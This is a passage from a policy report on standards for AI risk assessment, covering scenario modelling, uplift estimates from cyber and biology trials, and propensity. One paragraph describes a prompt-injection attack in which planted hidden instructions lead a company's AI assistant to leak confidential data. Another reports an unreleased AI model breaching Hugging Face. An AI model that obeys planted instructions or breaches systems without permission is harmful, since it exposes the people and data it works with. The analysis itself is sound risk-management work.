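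OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before external release. The company also wants international standards, and Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes it on the need for "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards". Such baselines would apply to the safeguards, not to the analysis of how well they work.

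### Uncertainty, updating and documentation

The Code deals with uncertainty mainly by requiring a safety margin when a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for later improvements in capability, tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and safeguards that stop working. If the developer can't find a qualified outside evaluator, it must treat the missing evaluation as additional uncertainty. The list is sensible, but the Code doesn't specify the size of the margin or a way to calculate it. Suppose two developers each set a limit of a 10% chance of some harm per year, and each estimate 8%. If one adds a margin of one percentage point and releases its model, while the other adds three points and holds its model back, both can claim to have followed the Code.

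Most company frameworks were weaker still. The Oxford group found that the frameworks rarely made clear how uncertainty affected the choice of thresholds, though companies may have considered this internally.

The Code comes closest to a finished text in its rules on updating. The developer must state in advance which foreseeable conditions would undermine its justification for release. It must revise its report if one of those conditions occurs, the model gains new tools or abilities, there is a serious incident or a near miss, or better testing methods cast doubt on the old results. If the developer changes the model on purpose, it must finish the reassessment before releasing the change. The Code also requires revisions at fixed intervals, and each revision needs a version number and an explanation of what changed.

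The documentation rules are much more specific about tests than about the risk model. In its report to the EU's AI Office, the developer must describe how it ran and scored each relevant evaluation and attach at least five random samples of the AI model's inputs and outputs, or more if the office asks. The developer must also describe the results of its risk modeling and justify its estimates, but it doesn't have to hand over the risk model or list its inputs. An official could therefore check whether a benchmark was scored properly but still be unable to recalculate the final risk estimate.

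### Graded rigor and risk tiers

The Code has no capability categories, but the amount of work it requires varies. Developers run light evaluations at chosen points during development and a full assessment before release. They can skip some duties, including outside evaluation, for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model. A model qualifies only if the developer foresees no materially different scenario, the model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks (small differences aside), and there is no other reason to expect a material increase in risk.

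This works like the nuclear rule for dropping minor contributors, but it has no numerical cutoff and no cap on the combined risk of all the models a developer exempts. It also applies to a whole model and a whole type of risk, not to single requirements.

Anthropic and Microsoft similarly used early warning signs to trigger a deeper assessment. Ziosi and colleagues consider such triggers an efficient way to set priorities, and rarely found them in general risk management standards. A committee could use these triggers to decide when an analysis must move up a category.

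Risk tiers, unlike capability categories, grade how dangerous a system is. The Oxford group brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to discuss common tiers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) defines tiers as categories of expected harm, each tied in advance to particular mitigations. In its example, an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while 95% and 5% might not be.

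The convening recommended an order of preference for building tiers:

1. **Quantitative tiers** where analysts can estimate probability and severity. Cyber risk looks like the best candidate, because the field has established methods and incident reporting, and minor harms will probably show up before major ones.
2. **Scenario-based tiers** where numbers would be too uncertain. The full scenario is the top tier, and partial versions of it are the lower ones.
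3. **Capability-based tiers** where even scenarios don't work.

The EU Code nearly reverses this order. Its tiers must rest on capabilities, and risk estimates are optional. Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that capability tests are simpler to run and avoid some of the uncertainty in estimating harm. But the tests establish only a lower bound on what a model can do, and they don't measure how much harm would follow if safeguards failed.

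A drafting committee could adopt the Oxford order as guidance on choosing a method. It wouldn't work as a scale of rigor, since a careful set of scenarios can be better analysis than a made-up number.

### Three clauses as supporting requirements

The table shows three clauses from the EU Code, each with a rough two-grade version. These drafts are illustrative, and no standards body has adopted them.

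| Clause in the Code | What it leaves open | Draft, lower category | Draft, higher category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 2.2: "appropriate systemic risk scenarios, including regarding the number and level of detail" | What a scenario contains, and when the analyst can stop adding more | For each risk, describe at least one full path to the harm, and give reasons for leaving out other known paths | Describe every known path that could change the decision, divided into steps that can each succeed or fail |
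| Measure 3.4: estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative" | Units, time period, baseline and sources | Place the yearly probability and the size of the harm in bands with stated numerical limits | Give a mean and a range for the added harm per year, and trace every input to its source |
| Measure 7.2: "conditions under which the justification in point (1) would no longer hold" | Whether anyone could tell that a condition had occurred | List the conditions and name who watches for each | Give a measurable trigger for each assumption that could change the decision |

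The clause on conditions needs the least work. A monitoring team can check whether "the classifier blocks fewer than 95% of attacks in the monthly test" (an invented figure), but "safeguards become less effective" is too vague to act on.

The scenario clause needs a stopping rule. The draft uses the one in the nuclear standard, where a contributor is significant if including it could change the decision. The amount of work therefore depends on how close the risk is to the threshold. A developer far below the threshold could leave out many more small pathways than one just below it.

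The estimation clause would cause the most argument, and I expect the committee to spend more time on it than on the other two requirements combined. To make even the lower category checkable, the committee has to agree on what the bands mean. It might define "moderate" as a 1% to 10% chance per year of more than 100 million euros in damage (these figures are also invented). Some developers who are comfortable with the word "moderate" would then have to commit to a figure that critics can attack.

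### Which text is nearest

In the matrix, "specific" means a reviewer could check most of the element from the wording alone, and "general" means the text covers the element but leaves most of the content to the developer. The company column uses the 2025 versions.

| Element | EU Code | ISO and IEC standards | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | General | General | General | Varied, and rarely published |
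| Uplift | Optional test method | Absent | Absent | Partial: some compare risk with a baseline |
| Propensity | General, with no rates | Absent | Absent | Limited: thresholds rest mostly on capabilities |
| Safeguards | Specific on security, general on misuse | General | General | Many measures, little on sufficiency |
| Uncertainty | General: a margin of no set size | General | General | Rarely explicit |
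| Updating | **Specific** | General | General | Varied |
| Documentation | Specific on tests, general on the risk model | General | General | Largely at the company's discretion |
| Graded rigor | Partial: light and full assessments | Absent | Absent | Partial: triggers for deeper tests |

The EU Code is the closest of these texts to a usable draft. It is the only one that covers every element in some form, and most of the leading developers have already agreed to follow it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has written a template company framework with passages matched to the Code's clauses (METR, 2025). This shows the Code can serve as an outline, although METR had to interpret for itself what some of the clauses require.

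A committee would need to rewrite the parts on risk modeling and estimation almost completely and add the grades. The Code's preamble recognizes that signatories may be able to rely on international standards where these cover its provisions, so a good standard could supply the missing detail on what "state of the art" means without anyone having to reopen the Code.

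## Requirements for scenarios and model structure

The EU Code leaves the content of scenarios largely to the developer, so a standard would have to be much more specific. If analysts miss a scenario or link two steps incorrectly, estimating the numbers carefully afterwards will not correct the error.

### What a scenario has to state

Analysts can quantify a scenario only if it specifies an actor, a target, a route from the first attempt to the harm, and the harm itself in some unit. Company thresholds often leave some of these out. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, found that developers often don't make clear whether they mean a novice or an expert attacker. Amazon's threshold, as quoted in that paper, specifies an actor (someone with roughly undergraduate knowledge of hacking) and a route (finding and exploiting valuable new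 vulnerabilities), but no specific target or amount of damage.

The following example has all four elements, and its numbers are invented. Criminal groups try to extort mid-sized companies by encrypting their files, and make 500 attempts a year. To succeed, they must complete three steps:

1. **Get into the company's network:** probability 0.5.
2. **Take over an administrator's account:** probability 0.2.
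3. **Encrypt enough files to halt the business before anyone stops them:** probability 0.1.

Each probability applies only to attempts that got through the earlier steps. The chance of completing all three is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, so five attempts succeed each year. If each success does $2 million of damage, expected damage is $10 million a year. This is the baseline, meaning the risk when the attackers have no help from AI.

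### Selecting scenarios and dropping them

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has developed a method for producing figures like this one and comparing them with the risk once attackers have AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into the number of actors, the attempts each actor makes per year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage per success.
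3. Estimate all of these without AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, which at present are mostly benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how each level of benchmark performance would change the estimates.
6. Combine the results into a distribution of yearly damage.

One method for choosing cyberattack scenarios combines three published lists. The first sorts attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the top operations of the most capable states. The other two cover sectors of critical infrastructure and types of attack. This gives 560 combinations, far too many to model. Modelers first remove those that are uncommon or unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military targets. Among the rest, they look for scenarios where AI would make attackers more skilled, let them attack more often, or allow something previously impossible. Cyber experts then check the selection.

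A standard could adopt the crossing of lists almost unchanged, because it lets a reviewer see which combinations the analysts considered. The rule for dropping combinations needs more work. Rarity alone is a poor reason to drop one, since an attack that happens once a century and does $5 billion of damage adds $50 million a year to expected damage, five times as much as the extortion example. Analysts should compare frequency multiplied by damage. They also need a cap on the total expected damage they drop, like the nuclear standard's 5%, because 50 dropped scenarios, each worth 1% of the example's $10 million a year, would together leave out $5 million a year.

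Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection process favors attacks that have happened before and could miss novel ones, such as an AI agent attacking autonomous vehicles with AI worms. They think such scenarios are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. Seven months after they published this in December 2025, one of OpenAI's unreleased models breached Hugging Face. A single incident doesn't prove them wrong about the size of the risk, but it suggests that analysts shouldn't drop a scenario only because the actor is new.

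### From a scenario to a causal structure

In the extortion example, attackers need every step in the chain, so the probabilities multiply. Real attackers often have alternatives. Suppose they can also get into the network by a second route that works 20% of the time, and they can try both independently. They fail only if both routes fail, so the chance of getting in rises from 0.5 to 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6, and expected damage rises from $10 million to $12 million. The calculation is different if using one route rules out the other. Murray and colleagues give the example of attackers who can smuggle data out through covert network traffic or through an insider with a USB stick, but can't risk trying both.

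Analysts can allow for routes they haven't thought of by adding a leak term, a small extra probability that a step succeeds in some unlisted way. The SaferAI team set this term to zero for simplicity, though they recognize its importance. In the original example, a leak of 0.1 at the first step would raise the chance of getting in to 0.55 and expected damage to $11 million. A standard should probably require a leak term even when its value is a guess, because zero is also a guess and is almost certainly too low.

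The baseline needs its own check. SaferAI draws on historical rates and incident reports, and has at least one expert review each scenario in full. To test this review, the team falsified three of the 12 probabilities in one scenario, along with the reasons given for them, and warned the expert that some values might be false. In all three cases, his comments were closer to the original estimates than to the false ones. For instance, the team had cut the chance of collecting the victim's files from 90% to 25%, and he replied that he didn't expect this step to be a significant obstacle. The result is mildly encouraging, but it comes from one expert who knew to look for errors. It also shows only that the original estimates were closer to his opinion, and the team had itself noted that the source material behind all three was weak.

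Loss of control is harder to fit into this structure. Murray and colleagues point out that it has no baseline in the same sense, because without the AI system there is no scenario.

### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying the three probabilities gives the right answer only because each one applies to attackers who completed the earlier steps. Experts can easily make the mistake of estimating the chances for an average attacker instead. Suppose half of the 500 attempts come from skilled groups, whose chances of completing the three steps are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, and half from unskilled groups, whose chances are 0.2, 0.1 and zero. The averages are still 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. But the skilled groups succeed in 4.8% of their 250 attempts, or 12 times a year, so expected damage is $24 million instead of $10 million.

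A Bayesian network can represent this kind of dependence. Each node is a variable with a set of possible states, such as "skilled" and "unskilled", and each arrow shows that one variable affects another. Analysts assign probabilities to the states of nodes with no incoming arrows. For every other node, they estimate the probability of each state given the states of the nodes with arrows to it. In the example, a node for the attacker's skill would have arrows to all three steps.

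Jackson and colleagues propose building such networks around risk thresholds. Analysts divide the elements of a threshold, such as the attacker's skill or the AI system's ability to run a whole attack, into variables they can estimate. One variable might be the quality of malicious code written with AI, with a probability that it reaches expert level. The analysts then connect the variables to a final node for the threshold, with states such as "low" or "intolerable". When new evidence arrives for one node, the network recalculates the others, including the possible causes of an observed outcome. If an attack in the example succeeds, the probability that a skilled group was behind it rises from 50% to 100%.

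The two approaches overlap in practice, since SaferAI also combines its estimates in a Bayesian network, with embedded fault trees and event trees. The main difference is that SaferAI starts by modeling particular attacks in detail, while the threshold approach starts by modeling the wider set of conditions, including defenses, that determine the level of risk.

Bayesian networks have their own drawbacks. A yes-or-no step with five yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 32 combinations of causes, and with ten causes it needs 1,024. Standard networks also can't contain loops, although attackers and defenders react to each other. The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues acknowledges both problems and adds that most current risk models are snapshots of one attack against one assumed set of defenses.

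A standard could combine these approaches by requiring analysts to draw the risk model's structure, identify causes that affect more than one step, and justify treating the remaining steps as independent. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models simply assume independence. That assumption is hard to defend because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection.

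### Detail and thin data

Splitting a scenario into smaller steps shows where a safeguard would do the most good, and smaller steps are often easier to estimate. They also match benchmarks better, since most benchmarks test narrow skills.

Adding detail to a risk model can make it less accurate. Murray and colleagues give the example of asking whether a state's hackers will get into a network. An expert can answer from general experience, which includes methods that nobody has written down. If the analysts divide the question into specific techniques, the estimate leaves out any they forgot to list. Experts may also have different attacks in mind when they estimate the parts, so the combined numbers describe no attack that anyone could carry out.

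SaferAI therefore stops dividing a step once an expert can estimate each part and the analysts have captured the ways AI could affect it. It leaves out steps that attackers don't need and avoids counting the same obstacle twice. It also keeps a step whole when there is data on how often attackers complete it but not on how they do it. Limiting the number of steps also saves experts' time, since estimating AI's effect in a single risk model can take them up to a month of part-time work.

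Biases compound as well. If experts overestimate every probability by 50%, a chain of three steps overstates the risk by a factor of 3.4, and a chain of six by 11.4. The number of possible pairwise correlations also grows, from ten among five parameters to 45 among ten. Some participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that current data justify complex risk models at all.

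A good rule would require analysts to justify splitting a step into smaller ones. A split is justified if they have evidence about the parts that they don't have about the whole step, or if a decision depends on one of the parts. Otherwise the simpler version is better, and a model shouldn't qualify for a higher capability category just because it has more steps.

### Searching for missing scenarios

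The method developed by Wisakanto and colleagues is a better way to look for unfamiliar hazards than crossing lists of known actors, targets and attacks, which will mostly produce variations on known attacks. It indexes hazards under four headings: the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to, and the parts of society it could damage. The upper three of the index's five levels are meant to give broad coverage. The specific hazards in the lower two are only illustrative, so assessors have to add hazards that fit the system they are assessing.

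Assessors then search the index in several ways. They imagine a single feature of the system at its highest plausible level, hold everything else fixed, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They also look at pairs of features that could be dangerous together, and at harms from both competence and incompetence. For example, a system might plan very well but misunderstand the side effects of its plan. Finally, they trace pathways forward from the system's features and backward from possible harms. If a pathway appears in only one direction, the search in the other direction missed it.

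In one of the paper's examples, an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions in the collection that a company's AI assistant consults. The assistant later reads the instructions and sends confidential data to an outsider. This attack would be easy to miss in the extortion scenario because the assistant already has access to the data, so the attacker can skip all three steps in the chain.

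The method trades depth for breadth by design, and it can't show that a search is complete. It would work best as a first pass, after which analysts model the most important results in more detail.

### The argument about coverage

No one has an objective test for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Jackson and colleagues report this as an open problem even in cybersecurity, where analysts can use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They know of no equivalent for biological and other weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation or loss of control. Modellers also lack an agreed formal structure, so two groups that structure the same scenario differently may struggle to compare their results.

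The most serious consequence is that the totals may be lower bounds, because adding up scenarios that cover only part of the risk will tend to understate it. A lower bound can still reveal the main pathways, but it is weak evidence that a system stays below a risk threshold.

Murray and colleagues found that credible scenarios needed so much detail that they had to give up some breadth, so they don't claim to produce a total. Instead, they suggest converting a general threshold into one for the scenario. For example, if a regulator sets a limit of $100 million a year for all AI-enabled extortion, and analysts believe their scenario accounts for 20% of the damage, the scenario's limit is $20 million. If the true share is 5%, the limit should be only $5 million. The comparison therefore depends on a share that nobody has measured, and a standard should require analysts to justify it as carefully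 as any step in the attack.

Analysts can use past incidents to partly check their scenarios and models. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing whether a network omits key variables, such as social engineering, and whether it would have predicted new incidents from earlier data. Analysts could also count how many of last year's known attacks fit at least one of their scenarios. If 150 out of 200 fit, they can investigate the other 50. Even if all 200 fit, the scenarios might still miss unreported or new attacks.

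### An illustrative set of requirements

The table lists draft requirements based on these points. They are illustrative, and no standards body has adopted them. The percentages come from the nuclear rule for dropping minor contributors. Each category includes the requirements of the previous one. A committee might leave out Category III, as the nuclear committee did in 2022.

| Subject | Category I | Category II | Category III |
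|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Name the actor, target, route and harm, with a unit and time period | Specify the actor's skill and resources and the target's defenses | Model separate versions for actors or targets that differ materially |
| Selection | List the scenarios considered and explain the choice | Cross published lists of actors, targets and routes, and search for unprecedented scenarios | Have a second team repeat the search independently |
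| Dropping scenarios | Give reasons that consider both frequency and damage | Drop only scenarios below 1% of estimated risk each and 5% together | Support the 5% cap with a bounding estimate |
| Causal structure | Show the steps, and state any assumption of independence | Include alternative routes, shared causes and a leak term | Build a second structure and explain any difference in the results |
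| Level of detail | Keep steps whole where evidence is thin | Divide steps that could change the decision, if there is evidence about the parts | Test whether a coarser version gives a different answer |
| Baseline | Give a source or reason for each non-AI estimate | Compare the estimates with incident data and obtain expert review | Test whether reviewers detect deliberately falsified values |
| Coverage | List known gaps and treat the total as a lower bound | Check the scenarios against past incidents and justify the share of the risk they cover | Justify an upper bound that allows for missing scenarios |

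## Requirements for estimating uplift

In the extortion example, criminals did $10 million of damage a year without AI. To find out how much an AI model adds to that damage, analysts estimate the same quantities again for attackers who have the model. The result depends heavily on how analysts express the change and on what they think attackers would use if they didn't have the model.

### Differences and ratios

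If a person completes a task with probability p₀ without an AI system and p₁ with it, uplift can be expressed as the difference p₁ − p₀ or the ratio p₁ / p₀. A rise from 1% to 2% gives a ratio of 2, while a rise from 50% to 60% gives a ratio of 1.2. But over 1,000 attempts, the first rise produces 10 more successes and the second produces 100.

Researchers also report odds ratios, which are easy to mistake for plain ratios. The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that access to large language models (LLMs) made novices 4.16 times more accurate on eight sets of on-screen biology tasks. That figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a difference of about 12 percentage points and a ratio of about 3.5. If the novices had started at 50%, the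 same odds ratio would have meant a rise to 81%, a ratio of only 1.6. A standard should therefore require the success rates with and without AI, from which a reviewer can calculate any of these measures.

Suppose that an AI model helps the extortionists take over administrators' accounts, so that this step succeeds 30% of the time instead of 20%. It also makes the crime easier to attempt, and attempts rise from 500 to 600 a year. (These numbers are invented, like the rest of the example.)

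- **Without AI:** 500 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 5 successes a year, or $10 million of damage.
- **With AI:** 600 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 9 successes a year, or $18 million of damage.

The AI model adds $8 million a year, raising the total to 1.8 times its level without the model. The higher success rate would add $5 million by itself, and the extra attempts would add $2 million by themselves. The remaining $1 million comes from the higher success rate applying to the extra attempts.

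In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) call these two effects efficacy uplift and volume uplift. They add target uplift, the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims. In the example, it would raise the damage per success above $2 million. Most tests of AI models provide evidence only about efficacy, so an analyst relying on them alone would have found $5 million of the $8 million.

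### What attackers would use otherwise

The $8 million estimate compares the new model with no AI. Suppose the criminals already had an older AI model. With it, they made 560 attempts a year and took over administrators' accounts 25% of the time. They succeeded 7 times a year and caused $14 million of damage, so the new model adds only $4 million.

Both figures are correct, but they suit different decisions. A developer deciding whether to release the new model can use the $4 million figure, provided the older model will stay available anyway. A regulator who has set a limit on the total extortion damage that AI adds needs the $8 million figure.

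Comparing each model only with the last one can hide a large increase in risk over several releases. Developers often do something similar, comparing a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model they have already judged safe. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* calls this a relative capability assessment, and allows modest gains without deeper testing if the new model still looks far from a threshold. That is reasonable for one release, but if six releases in a row each raise expected damage by 10%, the total goes from $10 million to $17.7 million, even though no single release looked alarming. Developers should also have to report a comparison with a fixed baseline.

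The no-AI baseline is getting harder to observe. Murray and colleagues built theirs mostly from data covering the previous two or three years, before attackers used AI widely. They assumed that any AI the attackers had could not solve even the easiest benchmark task in the study. Analysts who use incident data from 2026 can't make that assumption. If they treat recent attack rates as the no-AI baseline and then add uplift, they will count some of AI's help twice.

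Trials have a similar problem, because researchers decide what the comparison group may use. In one virology task set from Zhang and colleagues' study, both groups received the scientific paper that the task was based on. Participants scored 0.58 without AI and 0.53 with it, although the study found large uplift elsewhere. The researchers suspect that providing the paper removed the need to search the literature, which AI might have helped with. If a real attacker would struggle to find that paper, this result understates uplift. A trial can also overstate uplift, if it bars the comparison group from using something that real attackers would use, such as an older AI model that anyone can download.

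### Ranking the evidence

Five kinds of evidence bear on how much AI raises an attacker's chance of success. They run roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. **Benchmark scores** show what an AI model can do alone. They are better at ruling out help with a step than at establishing that a person using the model would succeed.
2. **Expert mapping** turns scores into the probabilities and quantities that a risk model needs. The results are in the right units, but they are still judgments.
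3. **Exercises by experts** test whether an AI model can get past a specific obstacle, such as a laboratory skill that most would-be attackers lack. If it can't, the obstacle still protects people, as long as the experts picked the right one. These exercises usually can't give a ratio, because nobody attempts the same task without the model. Experts also notice bad advice that a novice would follow.
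4. **Randomized trials** measure the difference that access to AI makes, for the people and tasks in the trial.
5. **Observed misuse** involves real attackers and real targets. It can show that AI helped with an attack, but it arrives late and includes only the attacks that someone detected.

Observed misuse is the strongest evidence that uplift exists, but a trial is usually better evidence of its size. Incident data can also show where AI helps. Murray and colleagues' methodology paper describes work by Rodriguez and others that drew on more than 12,000 real incidents. That team identified the steps that take up at least 10% of an attack's resources and measured how much AI reduced the resources those steps required. Incidents can also cast doubt on an uplift estimate, for instance if analysts predicted a tenfold increase in damage but the yearly totals barely changed.

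The order is different for volume uplift. A trial can't measure how many more criminals will attempt extortion once an AI model makes it easier, because the researchers choose the participants. Analysts have to estimate that number from incident data and expert judgment.

### Mapping benchmark scores to a scenario

In a pilot study for *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts what benchmark results implied for one step of an attack, in which a criminal group had to create and deploy malware against an S&P 500 company. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

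The experts looked at five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve them. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest task its AI model could solve. They estimated a 30–35% chance with the AI models of the time, or 1.2 to 1.4 times the baseline. With a model that could solve the hardest tasks, they estimated 40–65%, or 1.6 to 2.6 times the baseline.

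The experts had worked in two groups, which disagreed. On the fourth task, the final estimates were 55% to 60% in one group and 33% in the other. The first group argued that many criminal gangs have limited technical skill, so an AI model this capable would help them a lot. The second thought that real malware development is much messier than a set of isolated exercises. More benchmark results wouldn't have settled the argument, because both groups already knew what the hypothetical model could do. This disagreement is probably more informative than the averages. The pilot was also very small, with only seven experts answering every question, and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

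The later study by Murray and colleagues covers nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Nine experts worked on only one, ransomware attacks on small companies, and each had to make about 50 estimates. For the other eight, the researchers prompted a language model to answer as five different cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of October 2025 raised the risk above the no-AI baseline.

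That headline result depends mostly on the simulated experts' estimates. In the ransomware scenario, their probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the researchers combined all the factors, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. The human experts also disagreed with each other far more about quantities than about probabilities. Expert mapping is therefore least reliable for volume uplift, which trials can't measure.

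Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. For some steps, such as social engineering, they lacked benchmarks and had to infer AI's effect from scores on technical hacking tasks. The standard should require analysts to flag every such inference. Analysts should also replace a benchmark once AI models can solve all of it, because any better model would get the same score and therefore the same uplift estimate.

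### The trial in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest and longest randomized trial of AI uplift in a physical biology laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work alone on five tasks. The tasks used a harmless virus and together modeled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

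An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The assessors didn't know which group a sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop such models, helped fund the trial, but the researchers registered their main outcome in advance.

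That outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference is −1.4 percentage points and the ratio is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial is therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

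Other results point to a modest benefit from AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps across four tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

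After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks combined, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. An analyst therefore shouldn't calculate the combined effect by applying 1.42 to each core task and multiplying, which would give almost 2.9. The pooled analysis wasn't the planned test, so it deserves less weight than a planned result, although the alternative models they tried gave similar answers.

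### How many people a trial needs

The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

The standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

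n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, n = 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066², or about 320 people in each group. A one-sided test, which Hong and colleagues used, would need about 250 per group. They calculate that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

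Smaller effects require far larger trials. Detecting a 1.4-fold increase from 6.6% would take more than 1,600 people in each group, and it's hard to imagine anyone running an eight-week laboratory trial on that scale. Trials can be smaller if they measure steps that more people complete. Detecting a rise from 55% to 69%, as in the cell-growing task, takes only about 200 people in each group. But analysts then have to argue that success at the easier step predicts success at the whole task.

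Failing to detect an effect in a trial isn't evidence that the effect is zero. To show that risk stays below a threshold, an analyst using the pooled result should use a ratio near 2.6. For a best estimate, 1.4 is more sensible. The ratio of 0.79 from the main outcome is a poor choice for either purpose, because moving one or two people from failure to success would reverse it.

### Why the two biology studies differ

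Zhang and colleagues found a ratio of about 3.5 with AI models of roughly the same generation. They tested only 57 novices, but the effect was large enough to detect. On one virology test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts without AI scored 22%.

The gap probably exists because answering questions on a screen and working in a laboratory are different tasks. Hong and colleagues report that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video is better for showing how to handle cells. The AI models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents. An analyst could use the on-screen result for a planning step and the laboratory result for a hands-on one, but it would be a mistake to use the on-screen ratio for a complete biological attack.

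Both studies may understate what a skilled user could get from the same models. Zhang and colleagues found that the best AI model working alone beat novices using AI on most of the task sets with data. In the laboratory trial, participants had only four hours of training with AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis.

Developers have also run their own trials. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's tests with novices showed notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons and contributed to its decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. However, Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants. With groups that small, only a very large effect would stand out from chance.

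### Drawing out abilities, and the age of the tested model

Testers can underestimate uplift if they use a model less skillfully than attackers would. The Frontier Model Forum suggests testing versions that rarely refuse and working with the staff who trained the model. Like the EU Code, it also suggests matching the efforts of the relevant attackers. The Forum warns that testing one model at a time can miss what attackers could do by combining several. Jackson and colleagues prefer to assess the whole AI system, including its tools and interface, since those also affect how much help a user gets.

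Results also go out of date. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% by autumn 2025. Users also find better techniques after a model's release, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests adding a margin for this or limiting how long results remain valid.

Repeating a large trial for every release isn't practical. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running such studies periodically and applying the results to representative models. A standard could allow this if developers test how the newer model differs from the one in the trial. The table below uses invented limits. Under them, the laboratory trial would be too old to support a Category II estimate for a model released in autumn 2026, but it could still support a Category I estimate.

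The requirements are illustrative, and no standards body has adopted them. Each category includes the requirements of the previous one.

| Subject | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of uplift | Give the estimates with and without AI, as well as any ratio | Separate the changes in attempts, success rates and damage | Give a range for the total added harm and show what drives it |
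| Comparison | State what attackers would use otherwise | Compare with no AI and with the best AI model already available | Justify both comparisons with data on what attackers use |
| Success rates | Explain how benchmark scores lead to each estimate | Use structured estimates from several experts, and test the main obstacles in exercises | Use a randomized trial for steps that could change the decision |
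| Attempts and damage | Give a range and the reasons for it | Obtain separate expert estimates and compare them with incident data | Compare earlier predictions with observed misuse and explain the differences |
| Trials that detect no effect | Do not treat them as proof of zero uplift | Use the upper end of the interval when claiming that risk is below a threshold | Show 80% power to detect the smallest uplift that would change the decision |
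| Drawing out abilities | Test a version that rarely refuses, with commonly available tools | Match the skill, tools and budget of the attackers in the scenario | Test fine-tuned versions and combinations of models, and have an outside team try to improve the results |
| Age of the tested model | State its age and compare its scores with the current model's | At most 12 months older than the current model, with an allowance for improvement | At most 6 months older, with direct tests of the current model on the most important steps |

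## Requirements for estimating propensity

An AI system can help attackers, but it can also take harmful actions that nobody asked for. To model the risk from these actions, analysts need to know the system's propensity, or how often it takes them. They can estimate this rate reasonably well in a test, but applying the result to real use is much harder because a single line of instructions can change the rate severalfold.

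### Defining the rate

Before counting anything, the analyst has to define the class of actions, the population of situations, and the unit of exposure, such as a run or an hour.

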